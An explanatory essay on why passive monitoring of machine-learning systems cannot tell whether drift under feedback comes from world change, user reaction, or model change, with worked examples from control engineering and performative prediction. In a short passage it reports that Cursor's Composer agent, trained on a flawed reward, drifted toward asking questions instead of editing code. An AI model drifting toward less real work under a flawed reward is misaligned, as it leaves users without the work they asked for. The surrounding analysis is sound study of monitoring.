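# Why passive monitoring cannot identify the cause of drift under feedback

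## Drift, feedback and the three possible causes

Drift is a change over time in the distribution of a system's inputs, its outputs or the outcomes by which people judge it, or in the relations between these. Engineers watch for drift because a machine-learning model is fitted to data from its training period and can become less accurate when the data change. If the model also influences the people who supply its inputs, drift can come from the world, from users reacting to the model, or from the model itself. Operators usually watch for drift through passive monitoring, which means computing statistics on inputs, outputs and outcomes from normal use without changing anything to see what happens. They can detect a change this way, but without further assumptions they generally cannot tell which of the three causes produced it, however much data they collect.

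A change in how people use a chatbot could have any of the three causes. In the March edition of its Economic Index, a recurring study of how people use its chatbot Claude, Anthropic (2026) compared usage in November 2025 with usage in one week of February 2026. On the consumer site, coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent of conversations, and personal use rose from 35 to 42 percent. Anthropic attributes part of the fall in coursework to winter breaks in some countries that week. Users may also have been reacting to Claude. People with at least six months on the platform bring different tasks to it and succeed more often, which could reflect learning by doing, although Anthropic notes that early adopters may differ from later ones and that people who got nothing out of Claude have probably left. Anthropic also changed the system by releasing a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, in about the same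 week as the February sample.

If work, personal use and coursework add up to 100 percent, work stood at 46 percent in both periods. If the winter break had removed only coursework conversations, bringing coursework down to 12 percent of the total, personal use would have been about 38 percent and work about 50. The recorded figures are 42 and 46, so the holiday, at least in this simple form, does not fully explain the change. New users could account for the difference, since Anthropic reports that rising sign-ups from around February brought in more casual users. But sign-ups can have different causes. Some people would have joined whatever Claude was like that month, while others may have joined because a friend showed them a good answer from it, and the usage log looks the same in both cases.

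### The loop in three equations

Let $x$ be an input, $a$ the system's output and $y$ the outcome that follows. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) starts from the usual definition of drift as any change in the joint distribution $P(x, y)$. The change may be in $P(x)$ alone, as when a car detector trained on sunny days is used in snow but what counts as a car stays the same. Or $P(y \mid x)$ may change, so that the same input now goes with a different outcome. In practice, a monitor compares a current window of data with a reference window, as *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) describes.

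Kinds of drift do not correspond one-to-one with causes, as the hospital examples in *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) show. A triage model can change which patients arrive without changing what their symptoms mean, which is drift in the inputs. A model that predicts readmission can prompt staff to follow up with high-risk patients, who then stay out of hospital, which is drift in the relation. In both cases, the model's influence causes the drift. An ageing population also changes who arrives, which is drift in the inputs that no model caused.

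These hospital models sit in a feedback loop, an arrangement in which a system's outputs affect its later inputs or the outcomes by which people judge it. Three equations describe such a loop:

$$x_{t+1} = f(w_{t+1},\, u_{t+1},\, a_t)$$

$$a_t = g(\theta_t,\, x_t)$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = h(\theta_t,\, d_t,\, e_t)$$

The next input depends on the state of the world $w$, the users $u$ and the last output $a$. The term $u$ covers only the wants and habits that users bring with them, while anything the system has taught them enters through $a$. Because users remember earlier outputs, $a_t$ is best read as all outputs up to time $t$. Outcomes follow an equation of the same form. The output depends on the model $\theta$ and the input. The model may depend on past data $d$, through retraining or continual learning, and on its engineers' decisions $e$. In a frozen system, $h$ returns the old $\theta$.

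A passive monitor records $x$ and $a$, and sometimes $y$. It does not fully record $w$ or $u$, and no log contains the function $f$, which includes the users' reaction. Even $\theta$ may be unknown. A company that rents a chatbot often knows only the product's name, and *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) mentions that OpenAI occasionally updates both a model's weights and the standing instructions that accompany every query.

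### A counterfactual question for each cause

World change is drift that would have happened whatever the system had output. It is sometimes obvious. In the June edition of its index, Anthropic (2026) found that questions about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, and that they fell sharply on 16 April. The deadline would have been the same whatever Claude had answered.

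Model-caused user change is drift that happens because people or processes react to a model's outputs. Its effect is the gap between the actual inputs and what they would have been if the outputs had been different and the world the same. Measuring that gap requires specifying the alternative, because last year's model, a rival's model and no model at all would each give a different result. A likely example is the growth in multimedia requests to ChatGPT, from 2 percent of messages to just over 7 percent in the year to July 2025. Chatterji and colleagues report that these requests spiked in April 2025, after new image-generation features came out, and stayed high afterward. Without the ability to generate images, ChatGPT would probably have received fewer requests for them.

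Model change is a change in the rule that turns inputs into outputs. It has occurred if the same inputs would have produced different outputs at the two dates or, for a chatbot that answers partly at random, a different distribution of outputs. The release of the image features was a model change too, so in that episode one cause set off another. The effects of different causes also need not be additive. For example, a tax deadline brings in people who have never used the chatbot, and whether they come back depends on its answers.

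In systems that learn continually, a model change may itself be an effect of the other two causes. Cursor makes a code editor with an AI agent named Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor collects users' responses to the agent, converts them into rewards, trains the agent on them and ships a new version as often as every five hours. Part of the reward came from the agent's edits, and the agent received no penalty for code it didn't write. Training therefore pushed it towards asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of responses with edits fell until Cursor changed the reward.

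A chart of the falling edit rate would be equally consistent with users having begun to send vaguer requests. Running old requests through the old and new versions would show that the model had changed, but not why. Here $\theta$ changed because of $d$, the users' own reactions, which passed through a faulty reward. The operator of a system like this also has to ask whether the model would have changed if the past data had been different. A change in the world can affect the model in the same way, if a season of unusual requests goes into the next round of training.

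### Too little data, or the wrong kind

A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the data, together with stated assumptions, determines it uniquely. *A general theory of identification* (2020) credits the term to Koopmans, who in 1949 separated the problems that arise from small samples from the limits that remain "even from an infinite number of observations". A hospital that sees forty readmissions a month has a small-sample problem, which it can reduce by collecting data for longer. An operator with a complete log of a billion messages has an identification problem if two different causes would have produced that log with the same probabilities, and collecting another billion messages will not help distinguish them.

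A proof that a cause is identifiable shows that it could be determined with unlimited data, but not how much data is needed in practice. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of how to measure decision-making from recorded choices, one parameter is provably identifiable from a certain type of choice. Yet including that type of choice, while keeping the total number of choices the same, narrowed the parameter's confidence interval by only about 0.8 percent.

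In the second situation, the operator usually lacks an intervention, which means deliberately setting some part of the loop independently of what would otherwise have determined it. Barboza and colleagues give a medical example in which severely ill patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. The observed recovery rate among treated patients, $P(y \mid x)$, therefore mixes the effect of the treatment with the severity of the cases. It differs from the rate that would follow if doctors assigned the treatment regardless of severity, which statisticians write $P(y \mid do(x))$. If the mix of severity changes over time, the observed link between treatment and recovery drifts, although the treatment works as it always did for a patient of given severity. If severity wasn't recorded, nobody can tell this from the data alone. Barboza and colleagues also distinguish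 hard interventions, which fix a variable's value and cut it off from its usual causes, from soft ones, which replace the rule that produces it. In the loop, showing users randomly chosen outputs is a hard intervention on $a$, and swapping one model version for another is a soft one.

*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes computer scientist Judea Pearl's standard ranking of causal questions, which rises from seeing to doing to imagining. Passive monitoring belongs to the first level and experiments to the second. An operator who asks why usage drifted over the past six months is asking what would have happened otherwise, which is a third-level question. An experiment that starts today measures how users respond today, so the operator must still assume that they would have responded the same way during those six months. A comparison group kept on the old version throughout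 avoids that assumption, at least for averages. Records alone can rarely answer questions above the first level. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) recounts a 2022 proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all causal models, observational data leave the effects of interventions undetermined.

### Performative prediction

Much of the current vocabulary comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), who call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome being predicted. *Performative Prediction* gives a simplified example in which a bank judges an applicant likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey of the field, trace the concern to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would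 change the economy it described. For machine learning, Perdomo and colleagues added the distribution map $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from deploying the model with parameters $\theta$. In causal terms, it is the distribution under an intervention that sets the model to $\theta$.

Their map does not change over time, so the same model must bring about the same data whenever anyone deploys it. This keeps the mathematics tractable, but it also removes $w$ from the loop. Within the framework all drift is the deployed model's doing, and the problem of attribution never comes up. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, put the world back in:

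$$\mathcal{D}_t(\theta) = (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathcal{D}(\theta) + \alpha_t P_t$$

Here $P_t$ is a distribution that changes for external reasons, and $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, is its weight in the mixture. An operator who runs one model at a time sees draws from the mixture but not which component each draw came from.

Other authors have named the same phenomenon differently. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) uses "auto-induced distributional shift" for shift that an algorithm causes by its own behaviour. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024), Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues distinguish performative drift from intrinsic drift, their name for all other drift. They ran ADWIN, a standard drift detector, on simulated data in which a simple classifier's predictions attracted more cases of the predicted type. ADWIN detected the drift reliably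 except at the weakest setting, but it would have raised the same kind of alarm for intrinsic drift.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

When an alarm goes off, the operator will usually retrain the model, roll it back to an earlier version, or reset the reference so that the new data count as normal. Each response is right for one cause and can do damage if the cause is different.

Retraining on recent data suits a lasting change in the world, because recent data reflect the current relation between inputs and outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues observe that practitioners use it for all kinds of shift. In their bank example, retraining would fit the model to defaults that its own high interest rates had helped to cause, making those rates appear justified. If the cause is a fault inside the system, retraining can fit the model to corrupted inputs. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and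 ML Production* (2026), a review of engineering practice, notes that drift tests have difficulty distinguishing a parsing error from seasonal variation, and lists unnecessary retraining among the results.

Whether repeated retraining settles down depends on the mix of causes. Let $\epsilon$ measure how far the data move when the model's parameters move, $\beta$ how strongly the loss gradient responds to the data, and $\mu$ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Lee and Zrnic prove that retraining tracks its target, with an error that grows with the target's movement, if $\epsilon < \mu / ((1-\alpha)\beta)$, where $\alpha$ is the smallest weight the outside component takes. If half of the data always comes from outside, users can react twice as strongly as in the purely performative case before the guarantee fails. But when $P_t$ moves fast, each retrained model is already out of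 date when it is deployed. An operator who cannot tell these situations apart does not know whether to retrain more or less often.

Rolling back the model is the natural remedy for a bad update, but it doesn't help when the drift comes from an outside event such as a tax deadline, and it can cause problems when users have adapted to the new model. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) reports an experiment in which people using DALL-E 3 wrote different prompts from people using a less capable image generator, and more often reused or refined their earlier prompts. After a rollback, the older model would receive prompts that users had adapted to the newer one.

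Resetting the reference takes the least work and is sometimes correct. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people over 35 send a growing share of ChatGPT messages in nearly every country. If that shift has an outside cause and does no harm, the old reference is just out of date. But if the cause is a model fault or a slow feedback loop, each reset builds the latest damage into the standard for the next comparison. If Cursor had accepted the lower edit rate as normal, the alarm would have stopped and Composer would have kept editing less.

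## Proof that different causes can leave identical records

Consider a tutoring system with one input per day, the average difficulty of its users' questions measured from the long-run level, and one output, the difficulty of the exercises it sets. Part of today's input carries over into tomorrow's, users react to the exercises, and chance supplies the rest:

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + \beta\,\hat y_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}, \qquad \hat y_t = w\,x_t$$

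The number $a$ is the carry-over that would occur without the system, for example because a school course stays on one topic for weeks. The number $\beta$ measures how strongly users react to the output, and $w$ is the model's entire rule. Here $a$ and $w$ are plain numbers, unlike the $a_t$ and $w_t$ of the earlier loop equations. The shocks $\varepsilon$ are independent and have variance 1.

### One loop, three explanations

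Substituting the second equation into the first gives $x_{t+1} = (a + \beta w)\,x_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$. The inputs therefore depend on $a$, $\beta$ and $w$ only through the sum $a + \beta w$, which is the persistence of the series. In a steady state, the variance $V$ of the inputs satisfies $V = (a+\beta w)^2 V + 1$, so $V = 1/(1-(a+\beta w)^2)$.

Suppose the loop starts with $a = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.4$ and $w = 0.5$. The persistence is 0.7 and the variance 1.96. Later the operator finds a persistence of 0.9 and a variance of 5.26. A change in any one of the three numbers would account for this:

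| | $a$ | $\beta$ | $w$ | Persistence | Input variance | Output variance | Persistence with the system off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.96 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| World change | **0.7** | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.32 | 0.7 |
| Model-caused user change | 0.5 | **0.8** | 0.5 | 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.32 | 0.5 |
| Model change | 0.5 | 0.4 | **1.0** | 0.9 | 5.26 | 5.26 | 0.5 |

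The drift is easy to detect. With 1,000 observations from each period, the standard error of the estimated persistence is about 0.02 before the change and 0.01 after it. But the three explanations share the same persistence and variance, and given the same starting value and shocks, they produce identical inputs. No histogram, trend line or drift detector computed from the inputs can separate them, however long the log is. Gower-Winter and colleagues started from this limitation of ordinary detectors when they set out to build a separate one for performative drift.

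Logging the outputs distinguishes the third explanation from the first two. Dividing any output by its input gives $w$, so a single row of the log shows whether $w$ is 0.5 or 1.0. Logging the outputs does not help separate the first two explanations, because the model applies the same rule in both, so identical inputs give identical outputs.

The log doesn't even show which direction the world moved. If $w$ stayed at 0.5, the operator learns only that $a + 0.5\beta$ rose from 0.7 to 0.9. Perhaps users never reacted to the exercises, and $a$ itself rose from 0.7 to 0.9. Or perhaps $a$ fell from 0.5 to 0.4 while $\beta$ rose from 0.4 to 1.0, so that the change in the world lowered persistence but the users' stronger reaction more than offset it.

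The difference matters once someone acts on the diagnosis. Suppose the operator wants the persistence back at 0.7 and can change only $w$. If the world changed, the operator would have to turn the system off, since $0.7 + 0.4w = 0.7$ only when $w = 0$. If the users changed, halving $w$ to 0.25 would restore 0.7. An operator who halves $w$ when the world changed ends up with a persistence of 0.8. The operator could then see the mistake, but only by having intervened, which is no longer passive monitoring.

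This result does not depend on the equations being linear. In the mixture that Lee and Zrnic use, the outside process can reproduce any log with no influence from the model if the outside weight $\alpha_t$ is 1 every day and the outside distribution $P_t$ equals the distribution observed that day. The framework allows this because it does not limit how $P_t$ changes from day to day. An operator therefore cannot check from the log alone whether Lee and Zrnic's condition for stable retraining holds, since the condition includes the smallest $\alpha_t$.

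Attributing all the drift to outside changes can be far-fetched. If the data jumped after each of fifty model updates, the outside world would have had to change abruptly on the same fifty days. Most people would reasonably reject that, but only by assuming something about how the world behaves, because the log is equally probable whether the updates or outside changes caused the jumps.

### The same problem in control engineering

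Control engineers ran into this problem decades before machine learning did. They often want to learn how a process responds to its control signal while a controller is setting that signal. As Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, explain, safety or production often rules out removing the controller during an experiment, and in economic and biological systems the feedback may be part of the process itself. The textbook case is

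$$y(t) + a\,y(t-1) = b\,u(t-1) + e(t), \qquad u(t) = -f\,y(t)$$

where $y$ might be a temperature, $u$ the heating, $e$ a random disturbance and $f$ the strength of the controller's reaction. Substitution gives $y(t) + (a + bf)\,y(t-1) = e(t)$. Now replace $a$ by $a + f\gamma$ and $b$ by $b - \gamma$, for any number $\gamma$. The sum becomes $a + f\gamma + bf - f\gamma$, which is $a + bf$ again. Every such pair fits the data equally well, and *Identification of Closed Loop Systems* (2005), a university lecture, concludes that the problem has no unique solution.

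This is the tutoring loop in different notation. The temperature corresponds to the users' questions, the controller to the model (with $f = -w$), and $b$ to the users' reaction $\beta$. In the tutoring loop's notation, the pairs that fit are $(a + w\gamma,\ \beta - \gamma)$. Setting $\gamma = -0.4$ turns the world explanation, $a = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.4$, into the user explanation, $a = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.8$.

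Gustavsson and colleagues point out that knowing the controller $f$ exactly does not help, because the data still supply only one equation for two unknowns. The operator of an AI system is usually in this position, since they have all the model's weights but cannot deduce from them how users respond to the model.

The controller keeps $u(t) + f\,y(t)$ equal to zero at every moment, so an analyst can add any multiple of that sum to the equation for the process and get a different process that would have generated the same data. Gustavsson and colleagues show that the same is true for any noise-free, unchanging linear controller, with polynomials in place of the single number $\gamma$. They conclude that an analyst cannot in general test afterwards whether the data were good enough. The estimated process may fit perfectly and still be wrong. To know whether an estimate is unique, the analyst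 needs to know the order of the true process beforehand. The order is roughly how far back the process's memory reaches.

Such knowledge sometimes rescues the analyst. Suppose the tutoring system responded to the input of two days ago, so that $\hat y_t = w\,x_{t-2}$. Then

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + \beta w\,x_{t-2} + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

and the two influences appear as separate coefficients. The operator can read off $a$ directly, and $\beta$ too if the log gives $w$. No outside signal is necessary, but the operator must be sure that the world has no such delayed effect of its own. A school timetable that returned to a topic every three days would look just like a reaction to the exercises.

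Hu, Zachariah and colleagues (2025) give a general sufficient condition of this kind in *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems*. When the disturbances are independent over time, as in both examples above, the data are informative without any outside signal if the controller uses more past outputs (counting any extra delay in the process) than the process does, or if it uses more of its own past signals than the process does. In the original tutoring loop, the process depends on one past step and the model on none, so neither condition holds.

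*Causal Inference out of Control* (Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) applies the argument to digital platforms. The controller is a recommender system, the process is what users consume, and steerability is how much a different recommendation would change that consumption. In the linear version of the model, a recommendation may depend on the user's current consumption and on the previous recommendation. If it doesn't depend on the previous recommendation, the paper's condition for identifying steerability from a longer record fails. Two users with the same current consumption then always receive the same recommendation, as in the tutoring loop, so the record contains no comparison of different recommendations at the same level of consumption.

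### Estimating the system without a model of it

Spectral analysis avoids assuming an equation with a fixed number of terms. It splits each signal into frequencies and estimates the system's response at each one separately, dividing the cross-spectrum of output and input, $\Phi_{yu}$, by the spectrum of the input, $\Phi_u$. This works well without feedback, but with feedback the estimate can reflect the controller's behavior instead of the system's.

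Let $G$ be the response of the process at some frequency, $F$ the controller's, $R$ an outside signal added to the input and $V$ the disturbance. The loop is then

$$Y = GU + V, \qquad U = R - FY$$

Solving for the two measured signals, with $S = 1/(1+GF)$, gives

$$Y = S\,(GR + V), \qquad U = S\,(R - FV)$$

Next multiply $Y$ by the complex conjugate of $U$ and take the average. The outside signal and the disturbance are independent, so the products of $R$ and $V$ average to zero, leaving $\Phi_{yu} = |S|^2(G\Phi_r - F^*\Phi_v)$, where the star marks a conjugate. In the same way $\Phi_u = |S|^2(\Phi_r + |F|^2\Phi_v)$. The factor $|S|^2$ cancels, and with unlimited data the estimate tends to

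$$\hat G \to \frac{G\,\Phi_r - F^*\,\Phi_v}{\Phi_r + |F|^2\,\Phi_v}$$

The denominator must have a plus sign because it comes from the power of the input, to which both sources add. *On Frequency Response Function Identification for Advanced Motion Control* (Evers, Voorhoeve and Oomen, 2020) has the plus sign. *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems Lecture 10* (Enqvist) has a minus sign, although its formula for the input spectrum a few slides earlier has a plus.

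The limit is a weighted average of the true response $G$, with weight $\Phi_r$, and $-1/F$, with weight $|F|^2\Phi_v$. The engineer recovers the process if there is no disturbance. If there is no outside signal, $\Phi_r$ is zero and the estimate is $-1/F$, the negative inverse of the controller, whatever the process is.

In the tutoring loop $F = -w$, so the estimate is $1/w$. An analyst who tries to measure the users' reaction this way gets 2 before the drift and 2 after it, whether the world changed or the users' reaction doubled. The estimate changes only when $w$ changes, and $w$ was already available from the log.

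The one warning sign is that the estimate of 2 is the same at every frequency, which implies that users respond instantly, although they actually take a day. Gustavsson and colleagues trace the failure to methods that do not require causes to come before effects. Imposing that requirement helps with some loops but not this one, because the equations in the previous subsection already put causes before effects and still had infinitely many solutions.

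A weak outside signal makes identification possible but imprecise. In *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification*, Abdalmoaty and Smith (2024) study three standard estimators when the disturbance is small and the outside signal is periodic. For the usual single experiment, the variance of the estimate is roughly proportional to $1/|SR|^2$. Halving the outside signal therefore quadruples the variance, so the engineer needs about four times as much data for the same precision. The amount of data needed grows without limit as the signal approaches zero, and identification fails when there is no signal, however much data the engineer collects.

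### Deterministic predictions and their effect on outcomes

The tutoring loop concerns what users send next. Often the question is about outcomes instead, such as whether a borrower defaults after a bank has scored the application. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, asked when a record of features, predictions and outcomes reveals the effect of the predictions. In their model, features $X$ come from a fixed distribution, the prediction is $\hat Y = f(X)$, and the outcome $Y$ depends on both the features and the prediction, plus noise. The quantity they want is

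$$\mathcal{M}_Y(x, \hat y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y \mid X = x,\ do(\hat Y = \hat y)\,\big]$$

the average outcome for people with features $x$ if someone sets their prediction to $\hat y$. Identifiability here means that any function that fits the assumptions and matches it on the recorded pairs $(x, \hat y)$ also matches it on all others.

Their Proposition 3 shows that $\mathcal{M}_Y$ is not identifiable from the record if the predictor is deterministic and its predictions affect outcomes and can take more than one value.

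The proof constructs a function $h$ that ignores the prediction it is given and returns the average outcome under the deployed model's prediction, so that $h(x, \hat y) = \mathcal{M}_Y(x, f(x))$. In the record, the prediction for features $x$ is always $f(x)$, so $h$ and $\mathcal{M}_Y$ are equal on every recorded pair, and no amount of data collected under $f$ can favour one over the other. Because predictions affect outcomes, some other prediction would have led to a different average outcome for the same features. If a new model makes that other prediction, $\mathcal{M}_Y$ gives the correct average outcome but $h$ does not, so the record does not identify $\mathcal{M}_Y$.

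The rival $h$ describes a world in which predictions have no effect on anybody. So if a bank's scoring model is deterministic, the bank's own records cannot refute the claim that its scores forecast defaults but never cause them. The same construction applies to drift. If applicants with given features start to default more often while the scoring model stays the same, either their circumstances or their response to the score may have changed. The bank cannot tell which from its records, because it has no applicants with the same features and a different score to compare them with.

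Statisticians call this a lack of overlap, meaning that similar cases too rarely receive different outputs to allow a comparison. Overlap can be lacking even when outputs are not strictly deterministic, because fewer similar cases remain as the analyst has to hold more context fixed. Cheng and colleagues show this with US avocado sales between 2015 and 2018, treating price as the platform's action and past demand as the context. They sorted price and demand into high and low. Both price levels occurred in every context when the context was one past period of demand, but when it was nine periods, 73 of the 145 demand histories in the data never came with a high price. Those 73 histories made up 26 percent of the record. The context of a chatbot's answer may run to thousands of words, so exact repeats are presumably much rarer.

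Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also simulated what happens when this problem is ignored. Using about 200,000 records from US census income data, they generated outcomes that depended partly on a linear model's predictions, then trained a second model to predict the outcomes from the features and the predictions together. The predictions were nearly the same linear function of the features as the part of the outcome that the features caused directly, so the second model could attribute everything to the predictions, and it did. When the researchers replaced the deployed predictor with a very different one, the second model made large errors however weak the true effect of the predictions was. Its errors were larger than those of a model trained without the predictions, because the learning algorithm had no basis for separating the two effects and its arbitrary split was wrong. Mendler-Dünner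 and colleagues found that adding noise to the predictions fixed this, and that under further assumptions an overparameterised predictor or one with discrete outputs did too.

Their model assumes that predictions do not change who applies, that one person's prediction does not affect another person's outcome, and that a predictive model affects outcomes only through its predictions. The positive results may fail in a world that violates these assumptions. Proposition 3 still holds, because two explanations that coincide within a narrow class of worlds also coincide within a wider class that includes it.

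### The cost of leaving out the predictions

Many monitors track only features and outcomes. For these Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error that follows a change of model. Suppose that the outcome equals some function of the features plus $\kappa$ times the prediction. Train a forecaster on data from the time when the model was $f_{\text{old}}$, and let it be as good as any forecaster can be on those data. Once $f_{\text{new}}$ replaces the old model, the forecaster's expected loss rises by at least

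$$\frac{\mu}{2}\,\kappa^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[(f_{\text{old}}(X) - f_{\text{new}}(X))^2\big]$$

where $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss function curves. An upper bound of the same form holds as well, and for squared error the two coincide. If every prediction shifts by ten percentage points and $\kappa$ is one half, for example, the forecaster is off by an extra five points on every case. The added loss is zero only if predictions have no effect or if the new model makes the same predictions as the old one.

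In this calculation, only the model is updated. The world and the way users react stay the same, but the relation between features and outcomes still changes. Someone monitoring features and outcomes could easily mistake this for a change in the borrowers or the economy.

An operator cannot measure the effect of predictions by solving the bound for $\kappa$, even knowing how far apart the two models' predictions are and how much the loss rose. The function of the features may also have changed in the meantime, which can raise the loss by the same amount.

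### Where the impossibility holds

The impossibility result holds only when outputs follow from the logged inputs by a fixed rule and nothing is assumed in advance about how the world or the users may change. Many chatbots do not meet the first condition because they pick their words partly at random. Two people who send the same message can get different answers, and what they do next shows something about how users react. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that this kind of randomness makes it possible to identify the effect of any prediction that the old model sometimes made for the same features. It gives no information about the effects of answers that only a new model would produce. It also varies one person's answer at a time, whereas an update changes everyone's, and the two effects differ when users influence one another.

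Model change is the easiest of the three causes to establish. If the operator logs all of the model's inputs and outputs, and the same kinds of input occur in both periods, the operator can compare outputs for similar inputs. For a deterministic model, two different outputs for the same input prove that the model changed. If the two periods have no inputs in common, the log alone can't show how the old model would have treated the new inputs, but an operator who still has both versions can run them on those inputs.

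With random outputs, the comparison becomes statistical. Lee, Cha and Kim (2024), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, study how to test whether two samples have the same distribution of outputs given inputs, assuming that the same inputs are possible in both. They prove that when inputs are continuous, a test that limits false alarms to 5 percent for every possible unchanged rule also detects any given change at most 5 percent of the time, which is no better than raising an alarm at random. This happens because no exact input ever recurs, and a sufficiently erratic rule could treat neighbouring inputs in completely different ways. Assuming something like smoothness, so that similar inputs lead to similar outputs, can make changes detectable. That seems a mild assumption for most systems, and it is unnecessary for inputs that recur exactly, such as a standard question.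 Still, detecting model change depends on it more often than one would expect.

Seeing that the model changed does not prove that it caused the drift. In the tutoring loop, suppose the log shows $w$ rising from 0.5 to 1.0 just as the persistence rises from 0.7 to 0.9. If $a$ and $\beta$ stayed constant, then $a + 0.5\beta = 0.7$ and $a + \beta = 0.9$, which gives $\beta = 0.4$ and $a = 0.5$, and the update explains the entire rise in persistence. Control engineers use the same arithmetic when they switch a controller between two settings to identify a process. But the log would be the same if users never reacted to the exercises, so that $\beta = 0$, and $a$ rose from 0.7 to 0.9 that week. The calculation is valid only if the world and the users did not change, which an operator investigating drift is usually unsure of.

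Separating world change from user change is therefore the hard part, even with complete logs. With incomplete logs, even model change is uncertain. Imagine a support chatbot that offers refunds 80 percent of the time to customers whom a hidden note marks as loyal and 20 percent of the time to others. If loyal customers go from half to three quarters of those who ask, the refund rate rises from 50 to 65 percent. An analyst who has the messages but not the notes will see the same question getting a different mix of answers and wrongly conclude that somebody changed the model.

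Outsiders have even less evidence. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines whether a model provider's customers can tell that it has swapped in a different model. They can usually do little more than send queries and read the returned text, sometimes with the probabilities of individual words. An honest provider may also alter the text without changing the model. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, lists randomness settings, repetition penalties and default instructions as choices that providers make and rarely document. An auditor therefore has to ask whether any legitimate configuration of the advertised model could have produced the text.

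The *API-TAIL* test scores how surprising each response would be under the advertised model, adjusts for shifts that affect the whole batch, and counts the responses that remain surprising. On 26 honest services, it raised false alarms at most 6.9 percent of the time. In 13 of 16 settings, 200 requests gave it at least a 69 percent chance of detecting a provider that answered a tenth of requests with another model. Two earlier methods, calibrated against the same range of honest configurations, detected none of these providers in the settings where the researchers compared the methods.

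When the substitute was the previous release of the same model and requests used default settings, the test detected it 69 percent of the time if it came from one provider. It never detected the substitute if it came from the developer's own platform, even with twice as many requests. This auditor was also better placed than most, since it chose its own prompts and had the advertised model's weights for comparison. Someone with only a file of past conversations and a closed model can't choose the prompts or inspect the weights.

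## How a feedback loop can hide a change or its own influence

The drift in the tutoring loop was easy to detect, though its cause was hard to identify. Feedback can also keep a change from showing up in the data at all. Suppose the tutoring system adjusts its exercises to hold students' success rate at 80 percent. If the next group of students is less well prepared, the system sets easier exercises and the success rate stays at 80 percent. An operator who monitors only the success rate will miss the change.

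### Friedman's thermostat

The usual example is a thermostat, an analogy associated with the economist Milton Friedman. In cold weather the furnace burns more fuel, and the room stays at 20 degrees. Someone who compares the fuel bills with the room temperature finds no relation between them and might conclude that the furnace doesn't heat the house.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi works through a linear version in *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021). Adapted to a furnace, with $O$ for the outdoor temperature, $F$ for the warming from fuel in degrees and $T$ for the room temperature, it becomes

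$$T = O + F + e, \qquad F = 20 - O + s$$

where $e$ stands for chance events such as an open window and $s$ for errors in setting the heating. Both are independent of the weather and of each other. Substitution gives $T = 20 + s + e$, so the weather drops out. The covariance of $F$ and $T$ is the variance of $s$. Under perfect control $s$ is always zero, and so is the covariance, although each degree of heating still warms the room by one degree. Control doesn't have to be perfect for this to matter. If the outdoor temperature has a standard deviation of 5 degrees and the two errors have standard deviations of half a degree, the correlation between fuel and room temperature is only 0.07.

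Shalizi points out that an analyst who also has the outdoor temperature can find the true effects by regressing room temperature on both the weather and the heating, as long as control is imperfect. The regression relies on variation from errors in the heating, so better control requires more data. If those errors are half a degree, about 100 days of records are enough to estimate the heating effect with a standard error of 0.1. If they are a twentieth of a degree, the same precision takes 10,000 days, or about 27 years. With no errors, heating is an exact function of the weather and no amount of data is enough, as with the bank's deterministic scores.

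Nelson (2007) traces the idea to the British economist Alan Walters, who observed in 1966 that if a central bank stabilised income growth perfectly, money growth would vary and income growth would not. Milton Friedman showed little interest at first but had accepted the argument by early 2000. In *The Fed's Thermostat*, Friedman (2003) compared US inflation since the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room with a reasonably good thermostat. The Federal Reserve held money growth to 3.2 percent a year while the velocity of money (how often a dollar changes hands) was rising, then let money growth reach 7.5 percent when velocity fell. Inflation stayed low and fairly steady, so its correlation with money growth would understate money's effect on prices.

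However, Nelson notes that correlations between money and the economy would also be weak if the link between them were changing, and that the thermostat account does not distinguish this case from successful control.

### Causation without correlation

Methods that infer causes from records usually rely on two assumptions, the causal Markov condition and faithfulness. The Markov condition implies that two variables are statistically independent if neither causes the other and they share no common cause. Faithfulness is roughly the converse, that causally connected variables are statistically dependent. More exactly, it requires that the data contain no conditional or unconditional independences beyond those the Markov condition implies for the causal graph. An operator who infers from steady statistics that nothing has happened is relying on an informal version of faithfulness.

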